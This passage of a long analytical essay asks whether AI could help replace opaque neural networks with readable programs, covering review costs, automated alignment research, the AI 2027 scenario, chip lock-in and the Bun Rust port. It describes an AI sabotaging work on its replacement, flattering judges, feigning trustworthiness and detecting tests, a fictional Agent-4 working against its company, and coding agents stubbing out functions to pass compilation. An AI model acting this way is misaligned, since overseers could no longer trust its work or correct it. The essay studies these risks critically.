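At 40 characters per line, 100 million lines take up 4 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. The program would be 250 times smaller than the model, so the estimate is right only if more than 99 per cent of the weights file is redundant or unnecessary.

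Much of that reduction would have to come from facts, since the billion unrelated facts in the examination above would alone use 2.5 of the 4 gigabytes. But the facts can be stored outside the program. Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts and relationships, holds more than 500 billion facts, according to Scientific American. At 20 bytes each they would fill 10 terabytes, ten times the size of the model, but a person can still look up any of them. A readable replacement could be a small program with a very large database, and people could correct a wrong fact without changing the code.

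The estimate is least reliable for skills, because a count of concepts per minute covers what people know they have learned and leaves out what they picked up by eye and ear without noticing. Cyc's 25 million statements exceed the estimate's 10 million concepts, yet four decades of work on it haven't produced anything that converses like a language model. This suggests that the number of concepts isn't the main difficulty, though the comparison isn't exact, since a statement in Cyc is shorter than ten lines of code and people wrote many of them without modern AI.

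A careful reviewer might read 400 lines of code an hour and work 2,000 hours a year. At that speed:

| What to read | Length | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| The C code of the seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines | 22 hours |
| Stockfish with its readable formula | about 14,000 lines | 35 hours |
| Segerie and Gédéon's estimated program | 100 million lines | 125 years |
| A trillion weights, one per line | 1 trillion lines | 1.25 million years |

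A team of 250 could read the estimated program in six months. At $100 an hour, this would cost $25 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But the reviewers would have understood each part only separately, and many serious software faults come from two parts that are each correct but don't work together. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs. The program would also keep changing. If a tenth of it changed every month, about 150 people would have to read full-time to keep up.

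### Who could read it

Whether the program is transparent depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a bank's customer asks why the program refused her loan, and the decision used 200 of the 10 million concepts. An engineer could read the relevant 2,000 lines in five hours and tell her why. Rao proves that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole, and tracing a single decision uses this fact. Today's networks offer nothing comparable, so being able to trace decisions this way would be a large improvement for customers, courts and the engineers who repair the system.

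A safety inspector usually needs to know that something never happens, for example that the program never helps anyone make a weapon. Observing a thousand harmless-looking decisions doesn't establish this. The inspector needs either a proof, which requires a specification of what counts as help, or a way to search all 100 million lines for code that could contribute. Organised code makes the search easier, because functions have names and a reviewer can look for everything that calls a chemistry routine. But names can be wrong, and several harmless functions might together produce a harmful ability. A program is usually called readable if a competent person can follow any step and predict the behaviour of the whole from reading it. At this size, such a person could still follow any step, but nobody could predict the behaviour of the whole.

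Suzuki and Wang recommend that regulators plan for explanations that are always incomplete. A regulator might ask for a full account of a few dangerous abilities and accept ordinary testing for the rest. Dangerous abilities would be much easier to regulate in a system built from separate modules, since a company could leave out the chemistry module, whereas a neural network's knowledge of chemistry is mixed up with everything else.

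AI could review a program of 100 million lines. A thousand copies of a language model could read it in a day if each covered about 4,200 lines an hour, and they could compare far more pairs of functions than people could. People would then read the AI's summaries and the parts it had marked as suspicious. The AI reviewers could understand the whole program, but people would understand it only as far as the AI's reports were accurate. If the same kind of model had written the program, people would be relying on it both to write the code and to check it.

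## Whether today's AI can be relied on to build its replacement

One of the main reasons to replace a large neural network is that nobody can be sure what it will do in an untested situation, or what aims its training has given it. Under the replacement argument, a network of the same kind would design the system that removes this uncertainty. The argument therefore depends on people being able to rely on the builder before they understand it.

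An AI building its replacement might be unable to design a good one. It might design one with a serious mistake that nobody notices. Or it might deliberately do bad work to keep people from having a replacement.

Inability is the least dangerous of these, because a design that fails its tests leaves people where they started. It may also be temporary. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would be capable of safety research at the level of the best human experts. If he is right, an AI too weak to design a safe replacement is probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. The harder problem is getting dependable work from a capable AI.

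Where a complete specification exists, a proof checker can verify that the AI's work meets it. Relying on the AI for anything else, including writing the specification, depends on whether people can judge what it produces.

### Which research people can judge

Carlsmith writes about alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

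In "number go up" research, researchers can tell whether they succeeded from a single measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of internet text. In "normal science", such as most biology and physics, scientists also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are less precise, but scientists have a good record of answering them because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue, and they often disagree for generations.

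Even a grand theory doesn't count as conceptual in this sense if people can test it before they have to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, made predictions that astronomers could check.

People also judge research by its source. A reader who can't check a string theory textbook may still trust it because physics professors wrote it, and a scientist usually has good evidence that her colleagues are trying to get things right. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI. People therefore have to rely more on checking the work itself, which is difficult for conceptual research.

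### What kind of research would produce a new paradigm

Building a readable replacement involves all three kinds:

| Part of the job | How people can judge the result |
|---|---|
| Write a program that gives the same answers as a network | Measure how often they agree |
| Explain why some networks contain no short program | Run experiments that test the explanation |
| Decide whether a specification includes everything people care about | Try to find gaps, then argue about what remains |
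| Decide whether a program of 100 million lines is readable enough to trust | Mostly argue, because no accepted measure exists |

The last two rows are the most conceptual, and they are what separates a safe replacement from a merely capable one. A paradigm includes its own measures of success, so whoever designs a new one has to choose them. That choice was easy when transformers displaced recurrent networks, because researchers could compare both on the same language tasks. A readable system might score worse on such tasks and still be the better choice, as the old Stockfish formula might be for someone who wants to understand a chess engine's judgements.

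Researchers could make part of this conceptual work measurable. For example, they could give people a program, ask them to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and use the share of correct predictions as a score for readability. AI could then improve the score by trial and error. But a good score on ordinary inputs would be weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour, so people would still have to decide how much to trust the score.

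Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an AI that can be trusted to do safety research without major theoretical advances that nobody can test. He asks how much untestable theory people needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors. The comparison is fair for many properties of a replacement, since engineers can test a candidate in a laboratory before anyone depends on it. It is weaker for a replacement much more capable than its testers, because they may not know which tests to run. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will require some conceptual research.

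### Training on approval

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, thinks that AI can't supply this research if people can't judge it. Machine learning can train a model to find solutions that can be checked, because the checks provide a training signal. If people approve some bad solutions, the model will also learn to produce solutions like those.

He illustrates this with a foundation that in 2020 expects human-level AI around 2050. The foundation wants an AI that would tell it if this date were based on conformity rather than good reasons. It holds essay contests to find its own mistakes, but the judges always give the prize to an essay arguing that the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to write reassuring essays, because nothing in its training rewards telling the judges they are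 wrong.

Suppose an AI proposes designs for a readable system and is trained on a panel of experts' ratings of them. If the experts can't tell a design that really is understandable from one that only looks tidy, training will favour whichever is easier to produce. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive them, because it learns to produce whatever gets a high rating.

The objection doesn't apply to work that a computer can score reliably. A program that counts the points in a cap set, for example, gives the same result however persuasive the accompanying explanation is. For other work, companies have a commercial reason to reduce the problem. Carlsmith notes that an AI that flatters its developers would give them bad plans for building more capable AI, so they would try hard to fix the flattery. But he warns that they might fix it too late, and that undetected mistakes in safety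 research could do more damage than mistakes in other fields.

### Handing over the work step by step

Supporters of a gradual handover reply that people don't need to judge the final research, only to produce a first AI researcher they can trust, which can then help produce a slightly better one.

In one version, people train an AI to do what a particular expert would do in three months of work. Many copies of it then create and check an AI that can do six months of the expert's work, which helps create one that can do a year's, and so on. After 12 doublings, the AI could do about a thousand years of work. No generation has to check a successor that is very different from itself.

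If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that all 12 succeeded would be only 54 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it would be 89 per cent. Supporters hope to do better because a trustworthy AI researcher would look for mistakes in its successors and correct them. It could also train several successors in different ways, so that they would be less likely to share the same faults. These checks work if the error is in the successor's work, but less well if each generation's judgement of what counts as an error is also changing slightly.

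Yudkowsky compares the plan to people with an IQ of 60 supervising people with an IQ of 80, who supervise people with an IQ of 100, and so on until the first group supposedly controls a government. He also doubts the first step, because he thinks an AI able to imitate an expert would already be capable enough to reflect on its own aims and become dangerous. Supporters answer that the people at the start would have good reason to trust later generations, even without controlling them, because each generation would have checked the next on shorter tasks first. They accept that most of the difficulty lies in making sure the early AIs doing the research are not just pretending to be trustworthy.

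Another objection is that ten copies with three months each can't always do what one researcher does in six months, because some ideas depend on earlier ones. The supporter who described this version conceded that it would be inefficient and offered it mainly as an illustration. He expects developers to train the first AI researchers mostly on tasks with known answers, with a little human feedback. Later generations might discover better methods, possibly including formally verified distillation, which would prove that a new model faithfully imitates an older one.

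That outcome would greatly help the replacement argument, but it depends on skills and honesty carrying over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. Researchers can partly test this by training a model on one kind of problem and seeing how it does on another kind, whose answers they know but have kept from the model. No such test can include an unsolved problem, such as what a trustworthy, readable superintelligence would look like.

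Researchers also disagree about what to do if a test shows that an early AI researcher has bad aims. Training the model until it passes may teach it to pass without changing its aims. It is better to discard the model, train another by a different method and test that one. Critics think even this is risky, because developers who repeat it often enough may eventually select a model with the same aims that happens to pass.

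### What automated researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports the best results so far for measurable safety work. The researchers built agents with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had each one try to reduce a single fault in a language model. The ten faults included deception, excessive flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents repeatedly changed the model's training and kept the changes that improved its score. Their methods significantly reduced the faults and mostly preserved the model's general abilities.

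The improvements also appeared on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents had done more than learn to pass one test. But the researchers chose these faults partly because many already have public benchmarks. They contrast these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. The work also makes existing networks safer to use, which is valuable but reduces the pressure to replace them.

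Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no single score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of computing for the language model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

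Nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Instead, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was giving up on good ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half their language-model budget unspent.

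An agent that made the same mistake while building a replacement might try a few weak programs, find that none matches the network, and report that no readable version exists. People who trusted the report would keep the network for a bad reason.

Each agent could also send its paper to a separate AI reviewer. The reviewer found many of the faults that human graders later found, and it never recommended acceptance across 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use them to train better researchers. However, both papers deserved rejection, so these results don't show that the reviewer can recognise good research.

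Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. The agents repeatedly dropped attractive claims when the experiments didn't support them. The evidence therefore suggests that the agents had limited ability and judgement, but we can learn little from it about what a more capable AI would want.

The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do much better. They also point out that nobody knows how much AI development requires open-ended research of this kind. Improving the existing paradigm may require less of it than developing a new one, because the existing paradigm already has measures of success.

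### Automation favours work that can be scored

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on alignment. Coding and mathematics tests provide clear scores, and a model can't fake a correct answer. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, and current models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

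Some of the research on readable replacements is scorable and some is not. Suppose automation makes scorable work ten times as fast and other work twice as fast. If 95 per cent of the work on a better neural network is scorable, that project takes 12 per cent of its original time, a speedup of about eight times. If 60 per cent of the work on a readable system is scorable, it takes 26 per cent of its original time, a speedup of about four times. Both projects benefit, but the neural network's lead grows. This resembles Arthur's model, in which each new adopter makes the leading technology more attractive, except that here the advantage comes from AI research.

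The gap would shrink if researchers found good ways to score readability and safety. Carlsmith thinks automated experiments could help, for example by testing many ways for people and AI to judge difficult research together. He would automate the measurable work first and use it to learn how to automate the rest safely.

Lermen also argues that people won't be able to read what automated researchers produce. Ten thousand agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could cover about 10⁸ words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that. The comparison overstates the problem for checkable results, because nobody has to read every failed attempt at a proof. The problem is much more serious for conceptual work, where the reasoning is often the only thing to check.

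### Overseers that people can read

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a step-by-step handover in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system to help build the next. One system, Agent-3, tries to do what looks good to the company even when it isn't, much as Yudkowsky's objection would predict. Agent-3 then helps to align and test Agent-4, which turns out to be working against the company.

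In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts a new series of systems:

| System | Whether people can follow its reasoning | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Yes, because it reasons in written English | People, who can see that its aims are still wrong |
| Safer-2 | Yes | People, who judge that its aims are now right |
| Safer-3 | No, but Safer-2 can | Mainly Safer-2 |
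| Safer-4 | No | People, using arguments and tests written mostly by AI |

Safer-1 is less capable than Agent-4 because it has to reason in English. It made AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, while the lists of numbers inside a network can carry over a thousand times as much. A system that passes those lists from one step to the next can think more efficiently, but people can't read its reasoning. OpenBrain returns to a design more like Agent-4's for Safer-3, which Safer-2 monitors.

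Even Safer-1 and Safer-2 are not readable programs. People can read what these systems write while they reason, but the weights that produce it are as opaque as before. Lermen cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reaches its answer, and that the match gets worse in larger and more capable models. The lock-in to deep learning never ends in this scenario, because the company never has a system that can do the same job without neural networks.

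Safer-3 deepens the dependence, because people could not understand it without Safer-2. By Safer-4, the company has nearly reached what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that AI research is safe or good. The safety team knows that if Safer-4's aims are wrong, they will find out too late.

A defender of the chain could say this is acceptable if Safer-2 is honest and understands Safer-3 correctly. People often rely on experts they can't check, and a lock-in to safe systems might do no more harm than a lock-in to a decent keyboard. But typists can examine a keyboard and change it if they become dissatisfied, whereas the people in the scenario would have to ask an AI whether they had reason to be dissatisfied.

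The outcome depends heavily on what a trusted system like Safer-2 produces. If it only outputs a judgment that Safer-3 is safe, people have to keep trusting Safer-2 for as long as they use Safer-3. If it writes a readable program or a proof, people can check that once and keep using it, even if they later stop trusting Safer-2. A company with such a system could therefore use it to replace opaque networks one job at a time, starting with jobs that people can specify, and delay building Safer-3.

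In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps going partly because a Chinese rival is close behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't recommend either ending. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the team's later *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes about a decade of slower, more transparent development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies open about everything except their models' weights. Such an agreement could give people time to write replacements they can check, using AI systems they can still supervise.

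## Chips, software and sunk investment as barriers to switching

A company that had a trustworthy replacement for one of its neural networks would still have buildings full of chips bought to run neural networks, software that works only on those chips, and engineers who have spent years learning to use that software. These add to the switching cost, which is everything the company would lose or spend by moving to the replacement, including time spent behind its competitors.

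### How chips and algorithms select each other

Most of the work in running a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer that turns one list of 4,000 numbers into another has 16 million weights, and each weight is used in one multiplication. No multiplication depends on another's result, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can do thousands of them at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips of this kind. Engineers originally designed them for video games, which repeat the same simple calculation for every point on the screen.

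Ordinary programs are harder to run this way because they branch. A GPU usually runs its threads, which are parallel copies of a program, in groups that carry out the same instruction at once. Suppose 32 threads are each processing an order, and half of the orders qualify for a discount. The chip runs the discount instructions for 16 threads while the other 16 wait, then runs the other instructions while the discount threads wait. After five nested yes-or-no choices, each thread could need a different path, and the chip would have to run them one at a time.

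GPUs multiply matrices quickly, so a method that consists mostly of matrix multiplication is much cheaper to run on them. Researchers can train it on more data for the same money, so it gets better results, and its success gives chip makers a reason to build chips that multiply matrices even faster. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) traces this loop for transformers, which attracted better tools and more investment because they suited the chips already available.

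### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). In her definition, a research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning, which lost the lottery for about three decades. By 1989, researchers had both backpropagation and layered networks for recognising images. But training networks with many layers was impractical on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, because they handle instructions one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. Several groups built special chips for neural networks, but too few people wanted them to cover the cost. In the 2000s, researchers discovered that gaming GPUs could train these networks. Google researchers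 used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in a 2012 paper, and a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that uses some unusual operations. Researchers reported in 2019 that it ran reasonably well on CPUs but terribly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have worked better than ordinary ones, because finding out was too expensive.

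The same problem may affect the readable networks that OpenAI trained with almost all their weights at zero. Hooker pointed out in 2020 that the chips and software of the time could not take advantage of scattered zeros. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a chip that multiplies the whole matrix wastes 99.9 per cent of its multiplications. Part of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold extra computation those networks need may therefore come from the chips and not from readability. How much is uncertain, since a chip that skips the zeros would need time to find the nonzero weights.

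Hooker's history makes it unlikely that AI is unreadable because chips built for video games happened to suit neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which reason with explicit facts and rules. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited that work, as did several special machines of the 1980s. Even with these advantages, readable AI could not recognise a face. CPUs became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so hand-written rules had plenty of suitable hardware. Programs that AI writes in very large numbers have not yet had a comparable trial.

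Later work mostly extends Hooker's argument to transformers. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as the winners of the GPU era, because the speed of parallel arithmetic hides how inefficiently they learn from data. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, a rival method that refines a whole passage in repeated steps. The most useful reply is in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which recommends that researchers create a market for new kinds of chip by writing algorithms for them before they are common.

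There is some direct evidence that AI research has narrowed. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* reports Klinger and colleagues' analysis of about 100,000 AI papers. The variety of topics grew from the late 2000s, stalled in the mid-2010s and then began to fall, even though the number of papers was rising quickly. Companies studied a narrower range of topics than universities. The data end in 2020, before chatbots attracted most of today's investment. The essay also notes that the narrowing might be efficient if researchers had stopped working on dead ends.

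### What a replacement could reuse

A readable or verified replacement would not have to start from nothing. Some layers of the existing technology would be useful to it, and others would not:

| Layer | What it provides for neural networks | What a readable or verified replacement could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fast matrix multiplication | The CPUs that already sit beside the GPUs, and GPUs for any step that repeats one calculation many times |
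| Compilers and chip software | Low-level code tuned for particular chips | Little of it, but ordinary programming languages have mature compilers |
| Frameworks, such as PyTorch | Automatic calculation of the slopes for training | Useful only for small networks inside a hybrid system |
| Trained staff | Experience of training and adjusting networks | Ordinary programmers, and a much smaller number of people who can write specifications and proofs |
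| Benchmarks | Scores for a system's answers | All of them, since they ignore how a system works, although they give no credit for readability |
| Data centres | Power, cooling and fast connections between chips | Nearly all of it |

For a narrow job, the hardware hardly matters. Any processor can run Google's seven-line scheduling function, and the Python programs that beat language models at text games need no GPU. A company that switches to such a program frees some of its expensive chips for other work.

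Whether a large replacement would need GPUs depends more on how it works. If a program of 100 million lines used only a few thousand of them for each decision, it would run well on CPUs. A program for recognising faces might have to weigh thousands of small clues for every picture. It would then need the same kind of arithmetic as a neural network, and would probably be much slower without a GPU.

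Replacing a single network with a verified program requires no new chips, but the final step of Tegmark and Omohundro's verified-code programme is a worldwide standard for chips that run only code with a proof. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. Data centres would then have to replace their existing chips.

### Chips for one purpose

Chip makers are specialising further. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) compares chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Some keep the model's weights in separate memory next to the processor, and others keep them on the processor itself, which can then read them much faster. The faster designs tend to handle fewer kinds of work. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells its Groq 3 chip only as a companion for generating a model's output. Only GPUs and the large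 cloud companies' own chips, such as Google's TPUs, handle training, fine-tuning and inference alike.

A manufacturer could go further and build a single model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The model would run very fast, but the chip would be useless for anything else. Such a chip might not create lasting lock-in, though, because a newer neural network would make it obsolete just as a readable program would. Chips that can run any transformer are a stronger barrier, since their owners can keep using them with each new transformer.

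Hooker reports a rule of thumb that a specialised chip is worth making only if people will need it for more than three years. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the history of image-generating systems. Suppose a chip costs $50 million to design and saves its user $500 compared with a general one. Its makers must sell 100,000 chips before the savings cover the design cost. Deep learning creates enough demand for that, but a method that ten laboratories use does not. Chip makers can also misjudge a large market. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tesla wound down Dojo, its own AI chip programme, in 2025.

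AI might weaken this barrier by designing the chips. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) predicts that automated design will make it practical to produce a new chip for each purpose, instead of one flexible chip for many. In its example of self-driving vehicles, the cycle of improving hardware and software together shrinks from five years to 18 months. Suitable hardware for an unusual method would be much easier to get. But this is a forecast, and the paper doesn't report on a chip that AI has designed from start to finish. Cheaper design doesn't remove the cost of production, and Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for a chip factory in 2017. Companies that want better chips for neural networks can also use the same design tools.

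### The money already spent

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest spenders, plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their plans in January totalled a little over $640 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in one quarter than their businesses brought in. Google's parent company and Meta plan to raise a combined $180 billion by selling securities.

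A company that already owns its chips has the same reason to keep using them as a factory has to keep old machines that are cheap to run. Suppose a network costs $1.00 per thousand requests, with 60 cents covering the chips and 40 cents covering electricity and staff, and a readable program can do the same job for 50 cents. A newcomer would choose the program, but a company that has already paid for the chips would keep the network until they wear out, because running it costs only 40 cents.

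The comparison changes if the company could rent out the chips and earn 60 cents after paying for electricity and staff. Keeping the network then costs $1.00, including the lost rent, and the program is cheaper again. Chips are currently scarce. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google has more demand for its data centres than it can meet. So the money already spent does little to stop a company replacing one network at a time, and a company short of chips might welcome the replacement because it frees some up.

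Sunk investment in chips would be a serious obstacle to replacing most networks at once. Millions of GPUs would become unnecessary, their rental prices would fall, and the companies that had borrowed to buy them would lose heavily. These companies couldn't avoid the losses by waiting for their chips to wear out, because they keep buying more. If chips last five years and purchases stay constant, a fifth of the chips in use are less than a year old. If purchases grow by 84 per cent a year, nearly half are. As long as the boom continues, a switch would leave a lot of new equipment without a use.

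### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most detailed evidence that AI can make switching easier comes from ordinary software. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and forgotten or repeated releases kept causing crashes. Rust prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler rejects code that contains them. But Bun had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time for other improvements, and says his team would never have done it.

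In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to do the job in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. He first spent three hours working out a guide with the model for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Then about 64 copies of the model worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves and fixed. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes about 1.4 million checks on Linux, until the new version passed all of it on six platforms.

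When Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, so he had to tell the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. The finished version had 19 known new faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. For example, one useful step sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the version that users receive, so the step silently stopped happening.

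Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so his account is not independent, but outsiders have confirmed parts of it. Willison (2026), a programmer, searched his own copy of Anthropic's coding assistant and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which shows that the new version was in use. Prisma, a software company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, tested the Rust version on its own workload and found it better, but thought the parts where Rust's protections are switched off still needed an audit. Neither could check the cost or the 11 days. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, accepts the account but adds conditions that few projects meet: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the result.

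The price works out at about 31 cents a line. At that rate, translating a program of 100 million lines, the length Segerie and Gédéon imagine, would cost about $31 million. But the agents could see how to do every task from Bun's old code and check their work against its tests. A neural network's answers can also serve as test results, but its weights don't provide a readable method to translate. The port is therefore good evidence about the cost of rewriting the software around a network, but weak evidence about rewriting the network itself.

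### Leaving CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, is the best-known software barrier in AI. It includes ready-made code for common tasks, debugging tools, and software that lets thousands of chips train one model. Developers use it to write kernels, short programs that run on the GPU. Nvidia says about six million developers used CUDA in 2026 (Utro.ru, *ИИ-агенты начали ослаблять программный барьер Nvidia вокруг платформы CUDA*, 2026). Internal Amazon documents describe CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's AI chips, according to a Business Insider report summarised in 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026).

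Earlier methods of moving CUDA code to other chips often required manual work, as *HPCTransCompile* (2025) explains. Several companies now say that AI has made the move much faster:

- Jeremy Nixon, the founder of a start-up called Infinity, says its coding agents built a CUDA-like layer for the chip company D-Matrix in ten hours. Utro.ru notes that nobody independent has assessed its quality.
- Anthropic says one of its models needed about three days to get another model's prompt processing working on a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*. The usual time is six to twelve months.
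- Meta reports in *KernelEvolve* (2025) that its agents write kernels in hours instead of weeks, and that all 480 combinations of operation and chip it tested were correct.
- AMD says its conversion tool, which is a conventional program, kept up to 81 per cent of the CUDA code in one signal-processing application.

All these figures come from companies that benefit from them. Anthropic's appeared on a slide for investors before it sold shares to the public, according to 聯合新聞網's *不只桃花劫...輝達CUDA護城河將失守*, a Taiwanese report. Processing the prompt is also only part of running a model, which then has to generate its answer. Anthropic's purchases are better evidence. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that Anthropic will deploy AMD chips that use two gigawatts of power. Anthropic will lose a lot of money if its software doesn't run well on them.

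The software barrier is also falling for reasons other than AI. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, found that developers could write fast kernels for both Nvidia and AMD chips in the same style, by describing operations on blocks of data and leaving the details to software. Many developers also never use CUDA directly, because they work in frameworks that already support several kinds of chip. But Nvidia uses coding agents to improve CUDA, so its rivals have to catch up with software that keeps getting better. Each kernel also needs testing on many sizes and kinds of data, because a faulty one can produce results that look plausible but are wrong.

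These ports make it easier to leave Nvidia but not deep learning. If companies can run neural networks on whichever chips are cheapest, running them costs less, and a readable replacement has to compete with that lower price. The ports also show that AI can rewrite low-level code quickly when there is a reliable way to check the answers, a skill that would help someone building a replacement.

### The cost that AI may not cut

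A hypothetical company would gain $10 million a year for five years by replacing a neural network, for a total of $50 million. Converting its software would cost $30 million, and falling behind competitors during the switch would cost another $40 million. The total cost of $70 million is more than the gain, so the company keeps the network. If AI cut the conversion cost to $3 million, the total would fall to $43 million and the company would gain by switching.

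The margin is only 7, though. It would be 10 if the conversion were free, and if the delay cost 50 or more, no reduction in the conversion cost would make the switch profitable. The margin is also calculated as if money in five years were worth as much as money today. If the company pays the costs at the start and discounts later gains by 5 per cent a year, the gains are worth 43.3 and it barely breaks even. At 10 per cent they are worth 37.9, and it loses money.

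The delay itself has two parts: how long the switch takes, and how much the company loses each month. Suppose it takes 20 months at a loss of 2 a month. The company spends 8 of those months writing the new system, and the other 12 testing it, getting approval and moving customers across. If AI does the writing in one month, the switch still takes 13. But AI also helps competitors improve their networks faster, which might raise the loss to 4 a month:

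| | Gain | Conversion | Delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 30 | 20 months × 2 = 40 | −20 |
| AI cuts only the conversion cost | 50 | 3 | 20 months × 2 = 40 | +7 |
| AI also writes the system faster | 50 | 3 | 13 months × 2 = 26 | +21 |
| AI speeds up competitors too | 50 | 3 | 13 months × 4 = 52 | −5 |

The switch in the last row would pay off only if the company lost less than about 3.6 a month. AI therefore makes switching cheap when a company's competitors are slow, but it may not help much in a race, where each month behind costs more.

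Bun seems to be a counterexample, because AI saved more time than money there. Gergely compares the $165,000 bill to one engineer's annual salary, which is about a third of the cost of three engineers for a year, and the writing took about a thirtieth of a year. But checking the code took longer than writing it, even with an excellent test suite. Anthropic's coding assistant began using the Rust version about six weeks after the work started, but after nine weeks and 11 rounds of security review, that version was still available only as a preview. Developers replacing a neural network would have no such suite for the rare cases that matter most, and they would also have to discover a method before they could write it down.

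A company can reduce the delay by keeping its network in service while a separate team builds the replacement. It then gives up only the improvements that team and its computers would otherwise have made to the network. A large company gives up little by doing this for a narrow job. To replace its most capable model, however, the team would need many of the same researchers and chips as the next neural network.

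## Whether developers and users would choose to switch

A company that switches to readable systems may lose money only because its competitors did not switch too. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, uses a table to show what each company would gain from every combination of choices.

### Two developers in a race

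Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to replace their neural networks with readable systems. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

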